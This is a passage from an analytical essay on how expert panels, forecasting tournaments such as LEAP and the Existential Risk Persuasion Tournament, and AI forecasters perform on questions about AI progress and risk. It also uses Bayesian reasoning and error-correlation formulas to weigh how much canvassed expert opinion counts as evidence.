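Structured elicitation still requires someone to choose the panel. *Horizon Scan of Emerging Issues at the Intersection of National Security*, an IDEA study that covers military uses of AI, had 33 participants whom the project team recruited directly or through people already on the panel. When Hemming and colleagues asked participants in the reef study to recommend experts, the participants named 85 men and 37 women. Even the large Delphi on AI risks was partly opt-in. The team could count 826 people it had invited, of whom 163 (20%) took part. The other 109 participants nominated themselves on a public form or came through the team's professional networks. Saeri and colleagues accept that such volunteers may be unusually worried about AI. The experts also rated only risks in their own specialities, which may worry them even more.

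If everyone on a panel shares a mistake, discussion is unlikely to reveal it. Wintle and colleagues describe an earlier project in which experts predicted whether five findings in cancer biology would hold up. They expected success in 73% of their forecasts, and all five findings failed. They didn't follow IDEA, but a facilitator couldn't have helped much if none of them had a reason for doubt. A canvassing's broad invitation list can be an advantage over a small panel here. An organiser could combine the strengths of both by collecting mechanisms from the Elon essays and having a panel estimate how likely they are. Participants in the national security study did something similar when they proposed their own issues before scoring any.

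Feedback can also bring panellists' estimates closer together without making them more accurate. Suppose five panellists estimate the chance of a serious loss of human control at 5%, 10%, 20%, 50% and 80%. They see that the median is 20%, and each moves halfway towards it, giving 12.5%, 15%, 20%, 35% and 50%. The range has halved and the panel looks much more certain, but the median is the same and the panellists have learned only what the others think. *Exploring perceived barriers, drivers, impacts and the need for evaluation*, a Delphi study on health research, mentions the common criticism that the method forces consensus, and its organisers decided not to seek it. IDEA's organisers don't ask for consensus either, but members still see one another's estimates.

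The best protection is to publish both the first and last rounds, along with the reasons people gave for changing their answers. If they mention a new fact or a misread question, the agreement counts as evidence. If they write only that they had been out of line with the group, the first round is the better guide to how much the experts disagree. Experts may also revise too little. Saeri and colleagues filled in each expert's previous answers in later rounds to save time, which may have encouraged people to leave them unchanged.

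For the choice between sudden and gradual dangers, the most serious problem is the shortage of suitable test questions. An organiser could ask specialists what share of appeals against automated welfare decisions succeeded last year, or how often officials overruled a particular system. Experts who gave calibrated answers would deserve more trust on next year's figures. But the validation studies of Cooke's method don't show that this success carries over to a very different kind of question, such as whether people will be able to take back control of important decisions in 2045. Those studies tested the experts' weights on other questions from the same set, and almost never on the distant or unmeasured quantities that the experts were hired to estimate.

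## How forecasting tournaments and panels work and how they have done on AI

Cooke's method uses test questions to decide which experts to trust on other questions. Forecasting tournaments and panels score the forecasts themselves, so they can use only questions that events will settle, but anyone can check their record on AI. The forecasters have often underestimated how quickly AI would improve, and so far their accuracy on short-term questions has not shown whose views of the long-term dangers are best.

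### From a question to a score

In tournaments and panels, organisers write questions, people forecast the answers, events resolve the questions, and the organisers score each forecast and combine all the forecasts on a question into one. For example, the Forecasting Research Institute asked LEAP, its monthly panel of AI experts, what percentage of American ride-hailing trips self-driving vehicles would provide in 2027. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) gives the full wording, which defines a self-driving vehicle by an engineering standard, names company reports as the source, sets a cut-off date, and calls for at least three outside experts if the companies don't publish enough. Panellists also saw an estimate of the current figure, 0.27%.

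In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland, a professional superforecaster who also works on LEAP, described how he answered one question. He first looked for small print that could decide the result, such as a possible change to the engineering standard. Then he looked for a trend and found that the trips the question counted were roughly doubling each year. Three doublings from 0.27% gave him his 2027 forecast of 2.2%. Finally, he imagined that his forecast had been wrong and considered why. An accident might have led to tighter rules, or Tesla might have turned many of its existing cars into taxis.

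For a yes-or-no question, a forecaster gives a probability and receives a Brier score. For a quantity, LEAP's panellists usually give three numbers, which they think the true value has a 25%, 50% and 75% chance of falling below. If *q* is one of these numbers, *t* is its percentage written as a fraction and *y* is the true value, the penalty is

*t* × (*y* − *q*) if the number was too low, and (1 − *t*) × (*q* − *y*) if it was too high

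For the lowest number, *t* is 0.25, so overshooting is penalized three times as heavily as undershooting by the same amount. Forecasters therefore do best, on average, by choosing a number they think has a 25% chance of being too high. The median expert's three numbers for self-driving trips in 2027 were about 2%, 7% and 15%. If the true figure were 5%, the penalties would be about 0.75, 1 and 2.5.

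Organisers usually combine the forecasts by taking the median, which a single extreme answer barely changes. Murphy and colleagues note that the median does well in many settings, though more elaborate methods exist.

### The Good Judgment Project

Philip Tetlock found that the average expert barely beat random guessing, which left open whether anyone could do much better. Between 2011 and 2015, the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, a US government research agency, tested this by having university teams compete to forecast world events. A typical question was whether a particular leader would leave office by a given date. Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers led the winning team, the Good Judgment Project, which recruited thousands of volunteers.

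The project was also an experiment in which some volunteers took a short course in probability and some worked in teams, and both groups became more accurate. At the end of each year, the organisers called the most accurate 2% "superforecasters" and put them in teams together. The superforecasters stayed ahead for several years, whereas if they had only been lucky, their scores would have fallen back towards the average the next year. This is the best evidence that forecasting is a lasting skill.

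The project's statisticians also improved the averages by pushing them away from 50%. One formula replaces an average probability *p* with

*p*ᵃ / (*p*ᵃ + (1 − *p*)ᵃ)

where *a* is greater than 1. With *a* = 2, an average of 70% becomes 84%. This makes sense when forecasters know different things, because each of them holds back for lack of information that the others have. If they all rely on the same few articles, the adjustment only makes the group overconfident.

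These results cover politics, and mostly events less than a year away. But most of the 60 superforecasters on LEAP earned the title in this contest, and the rest earned it on a public website that also specialises in geopolitics. Nobody had tested superforecasters on AI in a comparable way before the 2020s.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament with superforecasters and experts from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants worked through 172 questions on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change, some with answers due within two years and others not until 2100. They first forecast alone, then in teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. The organisers next merged the teams so that the two groups could argue with each other, and finally showed each merged team the reasoning of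 another. The organisers paid for accurate forecasts and for persuasive arguments.

Few participants changed their minds. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the median expert ended with a 20% chance of a global catastrophe by 2100 and a 6% chance of human extinction. The median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%, and the two groups disagreed most about AI. Participants who commented on the announcement partly blamed the format for the lack of persuasion. They exchanged written comments with about a dozen mostly anonymous teammates, and one recalled that replies usually took more than a week, and by then he had forgotten his own reasoning. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

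By mid-2025, 38 of the shorter-term questions had resolved, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares the forecasts with the outcomes. These are the probabilities that each group had given to the AI results that occurred:

| AI result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
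| Score on MMLU, multiple-choice questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| **Average** | **9.7%** | **24.6%** |

If each row is treated as a yes-or-no forecast, the average Brier score is 0.82 for the superforecasters and 0.58 for the experts. Answering 50% every time would have scored 0.25. But these are hardly four separate failures, because anyone who underestimated language models in 2022 was likely to get all four wrong, and the tournament ended a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

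The experts expected more progress than the superforecasters in climate technology as well as in AI, but in climate technology they were less accurate. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, when the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. Better information alone therefore doesn't explain why the experts did better on AI. Perhaps specialists tend to expect rapid progress in their own field, and in AI they happened to be right.

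Across all 38 questions, the superforecasters and the experts answering within their own field were almost equally accurate. Both groups did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, but individual forecasters in neither group beat a rule that extended the current trend, or even one that predicted no change. Many of the questions were about rare events that did not happen or quantities that changed slowly, which such rules predict well. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, which was probably enough to beat the no-change rule but not the trend rule.

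The organisers had also hoped that short-term accuracy would show whose long-term forecasts to trust, but they found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy and their estimates of the risks by 2100. This doesn't rule out that short-term skill helps with long-term questions, because participants may have differed too little in skill for 38 questions to separate them. For now, an alignment researcher cannot use short-term accuracy to choose between the superforecasters' low estimate of the danger from AI and the experts' higher one.

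### How LEAP chooses and pays its experts

The Institute started LEAP in June 2025 and plans to continue it for at least three years. Each month the panel gets five or six questions, some of which the organisers will repeat every year to see how opinions change. The first three rounds had 339 experts, along with the 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. Panellists explain their forecasts in writing, so readers can see why they disagree. Experts receive $2,000 for a full year, and there are prizes for accurate forecasts and good explanations. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each survey.

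The organisers also use some of these written answers to write new questions. In the first round, they asked panellists to describe the main weaknesses of current AI systems. They grouped the replies into seven weaknesses, such as false statements and poor long-term memory, and in the next round asked what share of the panel would still consider each one serious in 2030.

The organisers drew up lists of the people they wanted, so they could measure who was missing. They sought leading computer scientists, economists who study technology, staff of AI companies and researchers at policy institutes.

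| Group | People on the full list | Completed at least one survey | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science | 719 | 61 | 8% |
| Economics | 773 | 66 | 9% |
| AI industry | 1,640 | 57 | 3% |
| Policy | 881 | 96 | 11% |

About 7% of the people on the lists took part, compared with roughly 10% for Elon's 2026 canvassing. (The 339 experts also include people whom other invitees recommended.) The lower rate is not surprising, because taking part in LEAP takes far more time, but it means paying experts and scoring their forecasts hasn't removed self-selection. People with ties to effective altruism made up 14% of those invited and 28% of those who answered. Employees of the leading AI companies made up 18% of those invited and only 8% of those who answered.

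Murphy and colleagues weighted the answers to correct these imbalances, and the main results hardly changed. However, weighting would not reveal whether the company engineers who joined differed from the many more who didn't.

### Checking LEAP's forecasts

Only a few of LEAP's questions have reached their deadlines, but events have already overtaken some of its forecasts. The table shows four forecasts that have news so far.

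| Question | Median expert forecast | What has happened |
|---|---|---|
| Will AI solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem? | 10% by the end of 2027, 20% by 2030, 60% by 2040 | A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with AI, in November 2026 |
| Best score on FrontierMath, Tiers 1–3 | 55% by the end of 2027, 75% by 2030 | 87% in 2026 |
| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a programming test | 14% in 2026, 33% by the end of 2030 | 33% soon after the survey closed in December 2025 |
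| Longest software task that AI completes 80% of the time | 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours 6 minutes by May 2026 |

#### The Millennium Prize Problems

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for a solution to each of seven famous problems. Mathematicians had solved only one when LEAP's panellists answered in August and September 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) reports that the experts disagreed widely about AI's chance of success on these problems by 2030. A quarter of them put it at 50% or more, and another quarter put it at 10% or less.

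On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI, Claude (*An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, Understanding AI, November 2026). The proof was in a form that a computer can check line by line, and the next day the maintainers of the checking software certified it as correct (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Lean and Mathlib communities, November 2026).

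The headline alone doesn't show that the forecast for 2027 has come true, because the question requires a credible report from the Clay Institute that a solution has been found. A panel of five mathematicians must also decide whether AI made an original and important contribution that would probably have been impossible without it. The Clay Institute waits at least two years after publication before it accepts a solution. The answer for 2027 will therefore be "no" if LEAP's organisers insist on formal acceptance, but it could be "yes" if an earlier statement from the institute is enough. The answer for 2030 is more likely to be "yes", although the only previous winner waited about seven years.

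Mayland noticed the two-year rule and gave only 2% for 2027, 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040. Other panellists also pointed to the rule. The median of 10% for 2027 is therefore not an estimate of how likely AI was to find a proof by then, and some panellists who gave low numbers may have been less surprised in November than their forecasts suggest.

If the 2030 question resolves as "yes", that would not refute a forecast of 20%, since events with a 20% chance should happen one time in five, but it would count in favour of forecasters who gave higher numbers. The Brier score would be 0.64 for the median expert and 0.36 for Mayland. Mayland's better score would not show that his reasoning was right, however. He said the biggest influence on his forecast was a claim by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, that his company was about a year and a half from solving one of the problems. Press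 reports later identified that problem as one about the flow of fluids, whereas the proof that arrived was of a different problem and came from another company's AI.

Some of the sceptics' reasons have held up less well, including several panellists' argument that systems built on current lines could not do this kind of creative mathematics at all. Around the same time, the median forecast on Metaculus, a public forecasting website, was that the Riemann hypothesis would be solved in December 2059, though only 21 people had contributed. Another Metaculus question, *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024), requires the AI to work alone and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the result. Alpöge guided Claude's approach, so his proof may not count even after a journal accepts it.

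#### Mathematics and programming tests

FrontierMath, run by the research group Epoch AI, is a set of unpublished problems that take expert mathematicians hours or days. When LEAP asked about it in 2025, the best score was 19%. The median expert expected the best score to reach 55% by the end of 2027 and gave a 25% chance that it would exceed 70%. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* (2026) reports that an Anthropic model had already reached 87%, higher than the median forecast for 2030.

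LEAP's question covers the problems as they stood in April 2025, but Epoch has since revised the benchmark. The Institute promised to have models tested on the original problems if this happened. The revision is unlikely to explain such a large gap. In September 2026 another model scored 97.6% on the revised Tier 4, a harder set of problems that LEAP's question excludes, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026). If the official figure for the end of 2027 were only 87%, the scoring rule would give the median expert a penalty of 41 and the median member of the public, who expected much slower progress, a penalty of 67.

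The programming forecast proved wrong sooner. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after panellists had predicted 14% for 2026. Their median forecast for the end of 2030 was also 33%. A reader pointed out below the article that the test had only 15 problems. Four earlier models had each solved one, and together they had solved three different problems. GPT-5.2 solved five, including two that none of the four had solved. The forecast was still far too low, but on such a small test a few problems can look like several years of progress.

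#### Longer tasks and longer-term expectations

The last row of the table uses METR's measure of the longest tasks AI can complete, based on how long they would take a human expert. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median forecast of experts surveyed in April and May 2026 was that the longest task AI completes 80% of the time would grow from 1.5 hours to 3.4 hours by the end of the year. Three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for a new Anthropic model, 18 minutes short of that forecast. Companies have released stronger models since, so the forecast has probably proved too low.

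All four forecasts therefore look too cautious, but early checks like these are one-sided. A score of 87% in 2026 already shows that a forecast of 75% for 2030 was too low, whereas a forecast that was too high can't be proved wrong until the end of 2030. The questions that can be checked early will therefore show mostly underestimates, even if the panel's errors eventually balance out. The questions about 2026 will give a fairer result, because both kinds of error will be visible by the end of that year.

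The panellists have raised their expectations of AI. In spring 2026 the Institute repeated a question about how important AI will be by 2040, on a scale where 8 is comparable to electricity and 9 to agriculture. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rating rose from 7.86 to 8.06 in nine months, and the superforecasters' rose from 7.50 to 7.89. Superforecasters, who were more cautious about AI than the experts in the 2022 tournament, now expect it to manage eight-hour software tasks by 2028, two years earlier than the median expert does.

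### Forecasts about society

Benchmarks are easy to score, but a decision about gradual loss of control depends on what happens to people and institutions. In a survey, the website AI Digest asked 413 forecasters to predict both for 2025. According to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, their median forecasts were about right on benchmarks, too low on AI companies' revenue and too high on public attention to AI.

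These volunteers did better on benchmarks than LEAP's experts, perhaps because the survey attracted people who already expected rapid progress. Half of them thought AI would outdo humans at every mental task by 2030. The AI Futures Project suggests that their accuracy on benchmarks would "naively" mean the world is on course for this. But forecasters who expected AI to reach that level after 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it sooner, so the scores don't favour either view.

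Social scientists have had similar trouble forecasting social change. Grossmann and colleagues (2023), in *Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change*, ran two tournaments in which teams of researchers, with past data to work from, predicted monthly changes in life satisfaction, political polarisation, prejudice and other measures for up to a year. On average they were no more accurate than simple rules, such as assuming that the historical average would continue, or than the combined guesses of members of the public. Teams did better if they had studied the subject, used simple models and relied on past data.

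This was a hard test, because most of these measures change little in a year, so a simple rule is difficult to beat. But the result makes Anderson's claim about a slow loss of agency harder to accept on authority alone. If specialists cannot beat a flat-line forecast of polarisation over twelve months, their opinion on human agency over twenty years needs strong supporting reasons.

Another difficulty is separating AI's effect on employment from other causes. LEAP's median expert expected the number of Americans in a sample of white-collar jobs to grow by 2% between the start of 2025 and the end of 2030, compared with 6.8% if the recent trend continued. Official statistics will show whether the forecast was accurate, but not whether AI was the cause, because a recession could produce the same figure. Murphy and colleagues left questions about AI's own effect to a separate survey, which was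 already under way when they published their results in November 2025. Answers to those questions are more useful to policymakers, but nobody can score them just by looking up a number.

### Have AI systems caught up with superforecasters?

Human panels are slow and expensive, so it matters whether AI can do the same work. ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares the accuracy of AI systems with that of superforecasters. About half of its questions come from prediction websites, and these often require judgment about one-off events. Computers generate the rest from regularly updated data, such as share prices.

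In July 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander announced that AI superforecasters had arrived. The Institute largely agreed in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Systems from three companies were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters' median, and one, from Cassi AI, ranked above it on the questions from prediction websites. Seventeen entries were ahead of the superforecasters in a provisional ranking for the data questions.

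This was sooner than LEAP's panellists had expected. In an earlier round, the median superforecaster thought AI would beat the superforecasters on ForecastBench by 2028, the median expert said 2030 and the public 2033. Those forecasts remain open because they were about beating the superforecasters, not equalling them.

Good Judgment, the company that sells superforecasters' predictions, had already objected to the comparison in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026). The superforecasters answered one set of questions in 2024, while AI systems face new ones every two weeks. The Institute adjusts statistically for differences in difficulty, which adds uncertainty. On many questions, fast access to data helps more than judgment. And with so many entries, one might rank above the superforecasters by luck. If 20 weaker systems each had an independent 5% chance of doing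 so, there would be a 64% chance that at least one did.

The company has a commercial interest in the answer, but most of these points are sound. The Institute accepts that its comparison becomes less reliable as the human forecasts age. Luck is unlikely to explain the results of all 17 entries, although systems that share underlying models can benefit from the same luck. In another series of live contests, professional forecasters were still ahead of AI systems in May 2026.

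The comparison is also biased in the other direction. In a comment on *How well can large language models predict the future*, an earlier announcement about ForecastBench, a reader objected that the organisers were comparing a single model with the median of a crowd, which is usually much more accurate than the crowd's individual members. A system that matches the superforecasters' median is probably better than most individual superforecasters on these questions. This objection applies less to some of the leading systems, which now combine several models.

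The Institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026, which should give a fairer comparison if people and AI systems forecast the same questions at the same time. Until then, someone who wants a forecast for a checkable event in the next few months can reasonably start with one of the leading AI systems, but nobody has tested these systems on outcomes decades away.

### Long-term questions and the people who answer them

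Long-range forecasts can't be scored until the dates they cover have passed. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* evaluates long-range forecasting using predictions that experts made in 1988 and 1997, which Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues did not analyse for this purpose until 2022. The next large group of questions from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament will resolve in 2030. An alignment researcher planning the next few years will have to decide without a long-term track record for anyone who forecasts AI.

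The need for a clear resolution also affects which dangers forecasters consider. In the 2022 tournament, a catastrophe meant the death of at least 10% of humanity within five years. If people slowly handed every important decision to AI and nobody died, the catastrophe question would resolve as "no". This definition left out much of what the essayists in the 2026 canvassing feared, so the experts' higher estimates of AI risk are not evidence that sudden dangers deserve more attention than gradual ones.

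LEAP handles such subjects by asking for opinions, much as a canvassing does. Its question about how important AI will be by 2040 has no resolution, because the organisers consider it inherently subjective. The 2026 round also included a question about whether AI would make people better or worse at difficult decisions over the next 20 years, and 58% of experts expected people to get better, compared with 37% of the public. This is some evidence against a general decline in judgment, but nobody will score the answers. People could also make better decisions with AI's help while losing the power to overrule it.

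A panel could make forecasts that can be scored about part of this subject by asking narrower questions, such as the earlier one about errors that auditors plant in an AI system's recommendations.

Any such panel would still depend on volunteers. About 42% of the experts in the 2022 tournament had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. That movement is concerned about extinction, so the gap between the two groups' estimates of the risk may partly reflect who was willing to spend months discussing it. Scoring will eventually correct for this on questions that resolve, because it rewards accuracy regardless of motive. Like Elon University, the organisers have only volunteers' opinions to go on for questions about extinction or a permanent loss of human control.

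## Putting a number on the weight

Opinions that nobody can score may still be evidence. A reader can estimate how much by treating a report as an event in the world, rather like a positive medical test. A positive test is informative if sick people get one more often than healthy people do. In the same way, a headline supports a claim if it is more likely to appear when the claim is true than when it is false. The likelihood ratio is the first of these probabilities divided by the second, and Bayes' rule, a basic theorem of probability, gives its effect on a belief:

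posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Odds are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. The prior odds are the reader's odds before seeing the report, and the posterior odds are the odds afterwards.

Suppose the alignment researcher thinks there is a 40% chance that a gradual loss of human agency is a greater danger than a sudden catastrophe, and that a canvassing like Elon's would find a worried majority with probability 0.9 if this is true and 0.7 if it is false. These numbers are illustrative. In 1,000 such cases, the claim would be true in 400, and 360 of those would produce a worried majority. It would be false in the other 600, and 420 of those would also produce one. The claim is therefore true in 360 of the 780 cases with a worried majority, or 46%. The formula gives the same answer, because multiplying the prior odds of 0.4/0.6 by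 the ratio of 0.9/0.7, or about 1.3, gives odds of 0.86. A source with a ratio of 3 would have raised the 40% to 67%.

With the same inputs, a canvassing without a worried majority would have been much more informative, because the questionnaire tends to bring out worry even if the claim is false. The probability of that result is 0.1 if the claim is true and 0.3 if it is false, so the ratio is one-third and the belief would fall from 40% to 18%.

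### Estimating how often the headline would appear anyway

Most readers can easily judge how well a headline fits a claim, which gives them the 0.9. It is harder to judge how often the same headline would appear if the claim were false. One way to estimate this is to imagine the 2026 canvassing in a world where sudden catastrophe is the greater danger. With the same list and prompt, more people might have written about catastrophe, because some would have noticed signs of it, but Anderson and Rainie would still have had plenty of essays on agency to quote.

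The series' record gives a very rough check. All five of the scenarios for 2020 that can be settled turned out false, and most respondents had accepted three of them. On that evidence, a majority supports a false claim about 60% of the time. Even if majorities always supported true claims, the ratio would be only 1/0.6, or about 1.7. Five cases are weak evidence, and ticking a box beside a scenario differs from writing an essay. Still, the check gives no reason to think that 0.7 is far too high.

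The reader also has to choose which result to use in the calculation. The closed questions in 2026 don't show a worried majority, so the worry has to come from the essays. The more results a report has, the more chances its editors have to find an alarming one. If each of five independent results had a 30% chance of looking alarming by luck, there would be an 83% chance that at least one did.

The table shows how the answer changes with the inputs. The last three columns give the belief after the report for readers who started at 20%, 40% and 55%.

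| Chance of the headline if the claim is true | Chance if it is false | Likelihood ratio | From 20% | From 40% | From 55% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.3 | 3.0 | 43% | 67% | 79% |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.8 | 31% | 55% | 69% |
| 0.9 | 0.7 | 1.3 | 24% | 46% | 61% |
| 0.9 | 0.85 | 1.1 | 21% | 41% | 56% |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 20% | 40% | 55% |
| 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 18% | 36% | 51% |

The fourth row probably fits Anderson's contrast between gradual loss and a single catastrophe better than the third does, because nobody asked respondents to compare those outcomes. The third row better suits the simpler claim that people will lose some agency. The last row covers a possibility that follows from Alf Rehn's essay. If people lose their agency without feeling the loss, experts may worry about it less when it is happening than when it isn't, and widespread worry would then be slight evidence against the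 claim.

### Why 386 people are not 386 pieces of evidence

A ratio of 1.3 would be very low for 386 people if they had formed their opinions independently. Suppose each of them had a 55% chance of being worried if the claim were true and a 50% chance if it were false. Each worried person would then have a ratio of 0.55/0.50, or 1.1, and each unworried person a ratio of 0.45/0.50, or 0.9. If 232 were worried and 154 were not, multiplying all the ratios would give about 360, which would raise a belief from 40% to above 99%. If the 386 people provided only as much evidence as ten independent people, six worried and four not, the combined ratio would be 1.16 and the belief would rise from 40% to 44%.

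Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, worked out how many independent sources a group of dependent ones is worth. The simplest case is an average of *n* estimates whose errors all have the same variance, σ², and the same correlation, *c*, with one another. The variance of the average has a contribution from each person and from each pair of people, and comes to

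σ²/*n* × [1 + (*n* − 1)*c*]

An average of *m* independent estimates would have a variance of σ²/*m*. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of judgments:

*m* = *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*c*)

With 386 people, *m* is about 10 if *c* is 0.1 and about 3 if *c* is 0.3. As *n* grows, *m* approaches 1/*c* but never exceeds it.

| Correlation between errors | 10 people | 386 people | 10,000 people |
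|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 386 | 10,000 |
| 0.01 | 9.2 | 80 | 99 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.8 | 10.0 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.6 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

Elon could therefore invite 10,000 more people and learn almost nothing new about the future. INSEAD Knowledge, a business school's magazine, likewise tells managers that adding experts does not recover the information lost when experts depend on one another. *A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities* (2012) similarly shows that, when experts give probabilities for yes-or-no events, a large number of identical experts is no more accurate than one, while many independent experts together come close to perfect information.

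Nobody can measure *c* for the canvassing, because the events it concerns have not happened. Data on other groups of experts suggest that 0.1 to 0.3 may be too low. *On the Wisdom of Crowds (of Economists)* (Diebold, Mora and Shin, 2025) examines a quarterly survey of professional forecasters that has run in the United States since 1968. The correlation between forecasters' errors was 0.80 to 0.84 for economic growth and 0.58 to 0.65 for inflation. For forecasts one quarter ahead, averaging five people instead of relying on one reduced the mean squared error by 16% for growth and 34% for inflation, while averaging fifteen reduced it by only 18% and 39%. Diebold and colleagues concluded that five to ten representative forecasters provide most of the benefit.

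Some of that shared error comes from events that no economist could have foreseen, such as a sudden recession, and the people who answer Elon's canvassings are more varied than professional economic forecasters. Both are reasons to expect a lower correlation in a canvassing. But forecasts for 2035 also depend on events that nobody can foresee yet, and the people making them don't get the quarterly feedback on their errors that economists do.

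Broomell and Budescu's *Why Are Experts Correlated?* lists correlations from several other fields. When thirteen managers and sales staff at *Time* magazine forecast the number of advertising pages it would sell, the average correlation between their forecasts was 0.60. It was 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine and 0.84 to 0.97 in sports forecasting. These figures cannot go straight into the formula, which needs the correlation between the experts' errors. They measure how similar the experts' judgments were, and two excellent forecasters will agree most of the time because both are right.

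Agreement among experts is not a sign of accuracy either. Cooke's *Wisdom or Madness* compared expert panels' answers with the true values and found that agreement within a panel did not predict how well it performed. The "vast majority" in the 2026 headline is therefore weaker evidence than it seems.

### What makes experts wrong together

Shared information is the most obvious cause. In Broomell and Budescu's model, each expert weighs several signs, and the resulting judgment includes some random error. Two experts' judgments become more alike if the signs tend to point the same way, or if the experts weight them similarly. Similar training and public discussion of the subject both have this effect. The people who answer Elon's canvassings have read many of the same books and news stories about AI, and have probably used the same few chatbots. Many were also on the organisers' list for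 earlier rounds, so they may have read the worries about agency in the reports from those rounds.

The prompt is another shared influence. All the essayists had just read the same list of things that people "must" do, and averaging their views does not remove a bias they share.

Language models may now be a third. The Imagining the Digital Future Center asked the 2026 essayists whether they had used one, and 26% of the 197 who answered, or about 51 people, said they had. Another 52 people wrote something but did not answer the question, so the share of all writers who used a language model could range from about 20%, if none of those 52 did, to 41%, if all of them did. This range assumes that people answered truthfully.

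The share of paid survey participants who use a language model can vary widely. For *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) recorded keystrokes and pasted text while 250 people answered a survey about drones. They suspected fewer than 10% of participants on the recruitment site Prolific of using a language model, but more than 80% on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. They also cite an earlier online survey in which 34% of participants admitted using one. Elon's essayists have less reason to cheat, since most sign their work and the published method doesn't mention payment, so their 26% may be fairly accurate.

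Someone who asks a chatbot to correct their English can still contribute an independent opinion, and this help could make it easier for many people outside North America to take part. But the tools may also supply some of the ideas. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), 1,501 British adults gave their views on political proposals, and a language model turned these into paragraphs. The researchers asked participants to edit each paragraph until it reflected their opinion, but participants changed only 23% of the paragraphs, usually slightly. Professional writers would probably edit more.

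Suggestions can also change what people believe. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* reports two experiments with 2,582 participants, some of whom wrote with an autocomplete tool that favoured one side. Those participants' own attitudes moved towards that side. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* lists the death penalty and standardised testing among the issues, and describes the researchers' concern that one biased model could sway a whole population. The researchers chose biased tools, so the result doesn't show that ordinary chatbots push people towards any particular view of human agency.

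Even if every essayist who used a chatbot had used a different one, their errors might still be similar. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that on one set of test questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. If they had chosen randomly among the wrong answers, they would have agreed a third of the time. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

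The evidence is less settled for open-ended writing, which is closer to an essay. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) found that different models gave strikingly similar answers to questions with many good answers. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) showed in reply that much of the measured similarity comes from answering the same prompt. Pairs of answers to the same prompt that expressed different ideas still exceeded the original similarity threshold in 20% to 32% of cases. The pairs in *Artificial Hivemind* exceeded it two to three times as often, so some excess similarity remained. Schaeffer and colleagues also asked 15 models for metaphors about time, 50 times each, and 80.5% of the answers compared time to a river.

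That dispute lacked a comparison with people. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) provides one. In every language tested, the models' answers were more alike than people's. Switching between models restored some variety, but most pairs of models still gave more similar answers than pairs of people did.

We can estimate how much this matters for the canvassing. Diebold and colleagues proved that the formula for the error of an average still works when some pairs of people are more alike than others, if *c* is a suitable average over all pairs. If 26% of writers use language models, both writers use them in only about 7% of pairs (0.26²). If this adds 0.3 to the correlation between their errors, the average over all pairs rises by only 0.02, from 0.10 to 0.12, and the effective number of judgments among the 249 writers falls from about 10 to about 8. Language models are therefore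 a smaller problem than common reading and the shared prompt. If everyone used them, though, the same assumption would raise *c* to 0.4 and reduce the effective number to 2.5.

### Counting each fault and each finding once

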